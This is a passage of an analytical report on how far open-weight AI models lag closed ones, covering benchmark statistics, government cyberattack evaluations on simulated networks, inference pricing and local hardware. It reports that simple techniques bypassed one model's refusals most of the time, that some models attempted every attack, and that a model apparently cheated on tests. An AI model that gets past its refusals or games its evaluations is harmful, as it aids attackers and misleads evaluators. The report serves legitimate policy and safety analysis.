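Older public tests make the gap look smaller than it is because models now score near the maximum on them. Mozilla and others compare newer models on harder work. RedMonk's *open ai models* (2026) reports that both open and closed models had effectively solved GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. GSM8K can therefore no longer distinguish between models that differ greatly on other tasks.

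The statistical model that CAISI uses makes this precise. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from all the results together. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. On an easier task that DeepSeek's model solves 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.8 percent of the time, so the gap nearly disappears.

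Poor hosting, by contrast, makes the lag look longer by lowering the open-weight model's score. This mainly affects private tests. To keep the questions private, researchers often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer and instead rent the model from another company, which may have set it up badly. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights of GLM-5.2, running them on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two tests. Bad hosting therefore probably doesn't explain the PortBench result.

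Luck also tends to lengthen the measured lag, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The first model to reach a score has often done so partly by luck. Suppose closed models of a certain generation average 58 percent on a test, with a standard deviation of two points from run to run. Each model has about a 16 percent chance of scoring 60 or higher, but if testers run five, the chance that at least one does is about 58 percent. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models cross thresholds a little too early. Closed developers have also had some access to supposedly private tests. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, for instance, may have raised its scores and exaggerated the lag on that test.

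The last distortion is the hardest to correct: laboratories finish models well before they release them, and sometimes do not release the best ones at all. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but Cloutier and colleagues accept that American laboratories may spend longer on safety testing. The release date is usually what matters to a government that wants to keep dangerous tools from criminals. A government worried about who leads should also count the months between training and release, though it can only guess their number.

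Epoch AI expects its four-month figure to understate the true gap because of private tests and unreleased models. Tests also miss some qualities. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on the tests they picked. The lag is probably about four months on familiar kinds of problem and six to ten months on work that is new to the model. Bad hosting and luck could have inflated the upper figure somewhat, but they do not explain CAISI's results.

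### A steady lag can hide a widening difference

A lag in months doesn't measure how much better the leader is, because progress is uneven. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level closed models had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo had 323, which they had reached 177 days earlier. Closed models therefore gained about 31 points in the last 93 days, but only about 14 in the 84 days before that. A developer that stayed three months behind throughout would have seen its gap to the leader, in points, roughly double.

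The size of an index point can also change, because Epoch estimates all its scores together and they can shift as new results come in. In October 2025 its index had OpenAI's o3 at 144.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0. By May 2026 o3 had risen to 147.3 while GPT-5 had stayed at 150.0, so the distance between them had fallen from 5.8 points to 2.7 although neither model had changed. The seven-point gap between open-weight and closed models that Epoch reported in October and the eight-point gap it reported in May are therefore not strictly comparable, and the difference is poor evidence that the gap grew.

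Task length is easier to interpret. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)).

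That length was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. An open-weight model 4.4 months behind would manage about 6.9 hours, or about five hours less. If both figures doubled over the next 5.5 months, they would reach 24 and 13.8 hours, a difference of about ten hours. The lag would still be 4.4 months and the ratio would be unchanged, but a growing range of long jobs would be possible only with the closed model.

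Mozilla's fit has open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. But this is another straight line fitted to few models, and it deserves about as much trust as Doubleword's. Mozilla also found a gap of only five points on Epoch's index on September 1, compared with the average of eight earlier in the year. Neither figure includes Fable 5.2.

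### The few firms that publish

Each of these lags depends on a developer choosing to publish its model's weights. Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on November 16, 2026, without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It promised open weights only for smaller models in the series, according to a Korean summary of the announcement, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

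This was partly a return to Alibaba's earlier practice. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes the company's top models as closed since late 2025. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* records that Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, making it the first model in the "Max" line that anyone could download. Alibaba dropped this policy of open release after that one model.

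Withholding Qwen4-Max probably did little to lengthen the lag. In Alibaba's own charts, it beats Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test but scores 48.5 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scores 67.2. Moonshot had already published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag depends on the best open-weight model from any firm, so one firm can withhold its weights with little effect as long as an equal or better model remains open. The effect would be much larger if Moonshot also withheld its weights. With only American open-weight models available, the lag on December 3 would have been 177 days, the figure for Ergo, instead of 93.

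Developers may also delay releasing weights for safety reasons, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It presented the model on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model was better than planned at finding security flaws and needed more safeguards. It missed its announced release date and published the weights on August 28, under a more restrictive licence than the MIT licence of GLM-5.2 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. The delay added two weeks to a lag of several months, but the precedent may matter more, since a firm that will wait two weeks for safety reasons might later wait six months.

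Developers may stop releasing open-weight models for lack of money before they stop out of caution. Interconnects argues that demand for these models has little influence on who releases them, and that supply depends on which businesses can afford to give their models away. In mid-2026 it expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble first, perhaps before the end of the year, with the effect on their models visible three to nine months later. But it thinks a ban in one country would not work for long, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of users, and some other government would eventually pay to train one.

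If the leading Chinese developers stopped releasing their models' weights, the open-weight lag would grow by a day every day until another developer matched their last release. Criminals and small states would still have the models already published, but could not count on getting the next ones. China would lose nothing, because its firms and government could still use the closed versions. The lag that CAISI measures, between American and Chinese models, would not change. Until now the two lags have been nearly the same, because the best Chinese models have usually been open.

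## The gap in cyberattack and biological capabilities

A government that wants to keep hacking tools or help with pathogens from dangerous groups needs to know how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in those abilities. The general lag of about four months is an average over many skills, most of which, such as school mathematics and web design, raise no security concerns. Developers concentrate on what their customers pay for, so an open-weight model's lag in hacking can be much longer or shorter than its average lag.

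In the summer of 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model overall, but in cyberattack ability it matched a newer one, the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a month after GLM-5.2, did well on general tests but poorly on hacking tests.

### The AI Security Institute's July study

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, was its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

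AISI first gave the models 70 tasks that each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 call for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

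At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had picked the 70 tasks from a set of 96 so that it could compare the results with earlier results. When it used all 96 and allowed 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

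AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a whole attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so it finished level with Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older than GLM-5.2.

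AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months from the two kinds of test. It had earlier estimated six to ten months from unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag was more than seven months on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

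AISI gives the ranges less weight than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the knowledge to perform the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably underestimates their capabilities slightly.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use, at the prices their developers advertised.

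| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a range | Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One 100-million-token run on a range | Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| A task that both models solved every time | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| A task that both models solved every time | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

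The task prices are more useful because they compare finished work. On tasks it could complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about 1/45 as much as Opus 4.5. On the range, an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if the model failed by chance rather than stalling at the same step each time. AISI rented the open-weight models from other companies, so the actual costs of running them may differ.

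### Kimi K3 and Epoch's cyber index

Kimi K3 came out on July 16, and a week later AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. One of their tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and records how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models, which the two institutes did not name, averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

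On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, and the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The institutes called these results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench.

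The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. That is the right comparison for a government that wants to know who leads. But a criminal who cannot get past those safeguards cannot use the full capabilities of the model that scored 76.2 percent. For that person, the relevant change was the increase from GLM-5.2's 24 percent to Kimi K3's 32 percent. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards.

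The Decoder, a technology news site, offers distillation as one explanation for the contrast between Kimi K3's general and cyber scores. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable. If those outputs covered mostly general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have learned little about hacking from them, and Fable's safeguards would have kept out much of the hacking material anyway. If this explanation is right, the safeguards on a closed model also slow down anyone who copies it. But the explanation rests on an accusation, and Moonshot's next model, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, had closed most of the cyber gap by October.

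Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In mid-October, it was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines several hacking benchmarks into one score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that it trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. This lag is at the long end of AISI's range and longer than the four months Epoch finds for general ability.

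The choice of benchmarks probably explains some of that. According to Epoch AI, early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview missed most of Mythos Preview's advantage in developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) because both models scored near the maximum on the tests used. Harder tests, which Epoch's index includes, later showed this advantage.

Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step, though they differ on when closed models reached the same level. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues compare it with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier as the first model able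 to build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models began the same progression about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

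Irregular also found a flaw in a common kind of test. It planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change easier to find. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the lag is unclear, but the scores are weaker evidence than they seem of an ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software.

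### A steady lag and a rising level

Even an accurate estimate of how far open models lag behind the best ones doesn't measure how dangerous the open models are, which governments also need to know. Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by how long a human would need to do the tasks a model can do. On that measure, the best models went from 30 seconds in 2019 to about three hours in February 2026. The figure had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind.

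When the lag equals the doubling time, open-weight models can always handle tasks half as long as closed models can. Suppose that criminals could do serious damage with a model that handles five-hour tasks, a threshold invented for this example. On the Lyptus trend, closed models would have passed it around June 2026 and open-weight models around the beginning of December. The lag would stay at 5.7 months throughout, so an official who followed only the lag would see no change when a model above the threshold became available for anyone to download.

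An attacker can also get more out of a model by spending more on each task. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the length of the tasks it could handle grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5. On the same trend, that gain equals about ten months of progress. An attacker with more money can therefore pass the threshold with an older model.

Something close to the invented example happened in the autumn. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and in July AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that an open-weight model had done so. On three new cyber ranges, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's best model in June. Moonshot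 released it about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out and published its weights on November 4, nearly five months after. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the hacking ability of openly available models had risen.

The new ranges are more secure than the old ones. Faisal (2026) gives the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

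| Range | Where the model starts and what protects the network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company's network with antivirus on every machine, weak login methods disabled and signed traffic | Finished 3 of 10 runs; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10 runs; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack; patched machines and restricted accounts | Finished 1 of 10 runs | Finished none; best run reached step 21 of 23 |
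| Zero Energy | A network with no planted route and no known weakness | Finished none of 12 runs | Finished none of 12 runs |

AISI had turned off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. Kimi refused nothing.

By then, the best closed models had advanced further. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range AISI had built in every run they completed. AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027.

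### What simulated networks leave out

Nobody defends these networks while the model attacks them, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also built a route through both Doing Life ranges and The Last Ones, whereas a real intruder doesn't know whether a route exists. The three new ranges contain no cloud services, which many companies now depend on.

These omissions matter most for the price of an attack. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. Three runs in ten succeeded, so if failed runs cost as much, breaking into the first Doing Life network cost about $140 on average. On a real network, the failed runs might have alerted the defenders before one succeeded, forcing the attacker to start again elsewhere.

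The number of runs is also small. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, so the results support AISI's claim that the two models perform "comparably" but cannot show which is better.

The ranges measure whether a model working alone can get into one particular network. Some of what they leave out would help the attacker. A criminal can step in when the model gets stuck, and can try thousands of organisations to find one that has neglected its updates. The ranges are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor way to predict how many real attacks will succeed.

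### Attacks in the field

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes how attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Someone who buys resold access to a closed model doesn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, although the developer can still find the account and close it.

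The Centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The failure of both models on Zero Energy is consistent with this. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro got through Doing Life, a network set up according to baseline guidance, in three runs out of ten. That result is harder to reconcile with the Centre's judgement, although real defenders might well have noticed the intrusion. Moonshot had published the model's weights less than three weeks before the Centre's report, so most of the attacks the Centre had seen must have involved weaker models. Its judgement may not hold for future attacks that use stronger ones.

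Good practice is also unevenly spread, which divides people who otherwise agree on the facts. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* includes a reply from Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, who points out that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument works for organisations with engineers who can use an open model, but many of the most likely victims have no such engineers.

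### Removing attack material from training

Users can often train away an open-weight model's refusals, and GLM-5.3's refusals were weak even without such training. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Z.ai used its two-week delay in publishing the weights to evaluate the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That may give the partners some warning, but it doesn't remove the model's cyberattack capabilities. A developer that wants to publish weights and limit misuse has to limit what the model learns.

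Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the model's hacking abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). The company described how it measured and reduced the model's skill at writing exploits, an account that Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found frank and unusual for a product launch.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent, so without the removal the new training would have added 57.5 points. The removal eliminated 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Moonshot had made the 57.5-point gain in a little over three months. At that pace, the removal set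 the model back by two to four weeks, depending on whether progress is measured in points or in the odds of success.

Part of the reason may be that Moonshot started filtering late. According to Kimi's release post, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with extensive further training. Leaving material out of that later stage could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. The later stage also made the model much better at programming and long computer tasks, which are both useful to an attacker. A developer that filtered its data from the beginning might achieve more, but it could hardly filter out programming.

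Moonshot says it reduced the model's ability to write exploits. AISI's December tests do not show whether this worked, because they measured attacks on whole networks and did not test exploit writing. They do show that, even after the attempted removal, the model could match June's best closed models at breaking into networks.

Filtering by one firm, like withholding weights, does little while other firms publish their models. Anyone who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too limited can download GLM-5.3 instead. The White House's voluntary review of new models would not close that gap because it reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far.

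### Biology

There is far less official evidence about biological capabilities than about cyberattack capabilities. Between July and December 2026, government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan published assessments of the hacking ability of four open-weight model releases from Z.ai and Moonshot. AISI's comparisons give a lag in months only for cyberattacks, and AISI warns that its July results do not support any conclusions about other abilities.

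GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is the closest thing to a biological measurement in CAISI's results for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored within about four points of GPT-5.5, so open-weight models evidently answer textbook science questions nearly as well as closed ones. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model could guide a novice through practical laboratory work, which is the ability people fear. It also doesn't show whether a model matches an expert virologist, the point at which Hendrycks and colleagues would ban publication.

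Better evidence about biological capabilities is hard to get because a realistic test needs people, a laboratory and weeks of work. Evaluators also have to substitute safe tasks for the dangerous one and then argue about how closely the substitutes resemble it. A cyber range, by contrast, is harmless and cheap to run, and it automatically records how far the model got, so AISI can run it ten times for each model.

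The biological lag may be longer or shorter than the cyber lag. Developers compete to sell models that write software, and much of that skill carries over to hacking. Fewer customers pay for laboratory advice, so open-weight developers may put less effort into it and stay further behind. Filtering training data may also work better in biology, because removing the specialised literature on pathogens would sacrifice less of what customers want than removing programming would. However, the small protein-design tools that Pilz and colleagues worry about cost very little to train, and a comparison of language models would miss them. Until an evaluator publishes a measured lag for biology, governments can only guess whether the figure of four to seven months for hacking applies there too.

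## Falling inference prices and the premium for the best models

Criminal gangs and small states can use a published model only if they can afford to run it. The evidence on that cost seems contradictory. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the price of running language models was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much slower fall, and also that the cost of running the best models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

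People use "the price of AI" to mean three things. The price per token is what a developer or host charges for a million tokens. Output costs more than input, so analysts often quote an average that assumes three input tokens for every output token. The price of a fixed score is the least anyone must pay to get a given result, such as GPT-4's score on a test, from any model. This price matters to someone who needs a set level of ability. The cost at the frontier is the cost of running the best model on a hard task, which matters to someone who needs to be ahead.

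### The price of a fixed score

On each of six benchmarks, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model that matched an earlier model's score. In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 33 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 answered 53 percent correctly at $0.12. The price of matching GPT-4's score on these questions thus fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months, or 27 per year. Epoch AI's trend line through all the record-low prices in between gives a factor of 40 per year.

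At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on short programming problems fell 27-fold in 18 months, or about ninefold a year. At the fast end, 900-fold a year, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 seven months later. That is a 62-fold fall, and the annual figure assumes another five months at the same pace. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were recent and may not persist.

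Gundlach and colleagues worked out what it cost to run each model through a whole test, multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price on offer. They then fitted

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and β₂ gives the yearly change in cost between models with the same score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

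| Test | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Repairing public software | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

The software estimate uses only 13 prices and is consistent with no fall at all.

Most of the disagreement with Epoch AI is about what to count. Epoch AI compares prices per token, but newer models often use many more tokens because they reason at length before answering. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses 20 times as many, Epoch AI's method records a tenfold price drop while the customer's bill doubles. Gundlach and colleagues also started in April 2024, after the steep price cuts of the market's first years, and had almost ten times as many models per test. Their figure, a five- to tenfold price drop per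 year, is the better guide to what a user pays for a completed task.

Both teams found that prices fall fastest at the highest performance levels. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of a top-band score on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of a bottom-band score fell only 1.7-fold. A government trying to withhold a newly discovered ability should therefore expect it to get cheaper faster than average, at least at first.

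### The rising bill at the frontier

Models often get their best results on hard problems by working for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles in 2024. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so a record costs ten times as much. Their estimate that this cost rises 3- to 18-fold a year is rough, because only five to seven models set a record on each test in the period they studied.

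*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports large gains from bigger inference budgets in advanced mathematics and hacking, but much smaller ones in health questions and software engineering.

Over time, a programmer can pay less for the same AI help, or pay more for a model that does the whole job. Suppose she wants to fix a fault in a large program. In March 2023 she pastes a page of code into GPT-4 and gets a suggestion, using 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In late 2026 she can get the same kind of suggestion from a small model such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives its off-peak price in early September as $0.22 per million tokens of input and $0.66 per million of output. She can also give the whole job to Claude Fable 5.2, which reads the entire program, tries repairs and tests them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices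 per million tokens of $8 for new input, $0.20 for input the model has already read and $40 for output. A job that takes a million tokens of new input, 50 million of repeated input and half a million of output therefore costs $8 + $10 + $20 = $38.

| What the programmer buys | March 2023 | Late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tokens from a leading model | $37.50 | $16 | Less than half the price |
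| A quick suggestion of 2023 quality | $0.15 | $0.0013 | About 110 times cheaper |
| The best available attempt at the job | $0.15 | $38 | About 250 times more expensive |

The prices in this example are real, but the token counts are invented. The programmer may well think $38 is a bargain, because it buys far more than she could have bought at any price in 2023, but she now needs $38 where she once needed 15 cents.

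Token prices have changed much less for top models than for the cheapest ones. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, the same as Anthropic charged for Fable 5. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest model of the same generation, costs a hundredth as much, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years among the cheapest models but showed no clear trend among the most expensive. Du's method exaggerates the contrast, however, because it defines the top tier as models priced above $5 per million input tokens, which excludes any leading model that sells for less.

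Even between two leading models, per-token prices are a poor guide to total cost. OpenAI trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, and such a model can cost more per token but less per task.

### Why prices fall, and what a chip shortage would undo

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the fall in open-weight prices as a measure of technical change, and divide out the yearly improvement in chips to estimate how much came from better algorithms. Prices fell faster across all models, including closed ones, and they use the difference as a rough measure of shrinking profit margins.

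| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 times a year | 1.4 times a year |
| Smaller models and better software | 3.2 times a year | 3.3 times a year |
| Competition | 1.2 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 times a year | 11.7 times a year |

Developers make models cheaper to run partly by making them smaller and using only part of each model at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts computation about 18-fold compared with using all of them. Better software also lets a host serve many customers at once on the same chips and avoid repeating work.

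This method cannot distinguish technical progress from a subsidy that lets a host sell at a loss. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, says that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised compute. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, a host in another country can run them at its own expense, and the price it charges includes no Chinese compute subsidy.

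In a chip shortage, smaller models and better software would keep their value, since a model that needs a tenth of the computation would still need only a tenth. The gain from cheaper chips would reverse, and the gain from competition might too, because a host whose machines are already full has no reason to cut prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out in earlier work that competition can push prices down only to cost, while technical progress can continue.

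China had something like this shortage in 2026. On August 16 DeepSeek raised the output price of its V4 Pro model from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times, "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The company had suffered several outages, which it attributed partly to a lack of computing power. Tencent's cloud business had already raised its AI prices twice that year, and Z.ai three times (Xu, 2026, *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*).

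An analyst at KB Securities, a Korean brokerage, had expected DeepSeek to at most double its prices, because other hosts could offer the same open-weight models for less (The Asia Business Daily's *Are AI Stocks Really Overpriced?*). DeepSeek more than doubled them, even outside peak hours. Perhaps the other hosts had little spare capacity, or perhaps DeepSeek's customers did not want the trouble of switching.

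Export controls on chips may only partly explain DeepSeek's higher prices. The company was raising money and preparing to go public, so it had reason to show investors better margins. American cloud companies were also short of capacity, and memory for AI chips was getting more expensive everywhere, according to *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026). DeepSeek's next small model, V4.1 Flash, came out on September 10 at $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak (Yotta Labs, 2026). That was slightly less than its predecessor had cost since August, but more than twice the early-summer price of $0.28.

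If a shortage made compute four times as expensive, technical progress at the rate in the table would bring the price of a given score back to its pre-shortage level in about 14 months (log 4 ÷ log 3.2 ≈ 1.2 years). Chip controls can therefore raise the price of using a fixed level of ability for only a year or so, unless governments steadily tighten them.

### Frontier performance on a home computer

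When someone runs a model on a home computer, no hosting company can see or refuse their requests. The computer has to hold all the model's weights, so whether a model fits depends mainly on memory. Developers usually publish weights at one or two bytes per parameter, and users can compress them to about half a byte with some loss of quality. The largest gaming graphics cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed model of about 50 billion parameters with some memory left over for running it.

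Models of that size caught up with GPT-4 on some tests in under two years. In Epoch AI's price data, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4's score on short programming problems 16 months after GPT-4's release, and Phi 4, with 14 billion, passed it on the science questions after 21 months. Small models tend to do better on such tests than on long, unfamiliar jobs, so these results probably overstate how close they are to GPT-4 overall.

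The best open-weight models of 2026 are much too big to run on a gaming card. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters and would still take up about 375 gigabytes after compression. To fit on a gaming card, a model with the same ability would have to be a twelfth of that size. If developers put all of the 3.2-fold yearly technical gain into shrinking models, they would reach that size in about two years. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was already roughly four months behind the frontier on single tasks, so the total delay between a frontier model and a gaming-card model with the same hacking ability would be about two and a half years.

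The price of renting an AI ability can collapse long before the ability fits on a home computer, because much of the technical gain does not reduce the memory a model needs. DeepSeek-V3 calculates with only 37 billion parameters at a time, but the machine has to store all 671 billion. Hosts also save money by serving many customers at once, which someone running a model for one user cannot do. Toner's estimate that an ability takes a couple of years to move from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip still looks about right. A criminal firm does not have to wait that long, because it can buy a workstation with more memory or rent a server under a false name.

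### Whether buyers care whose model they get

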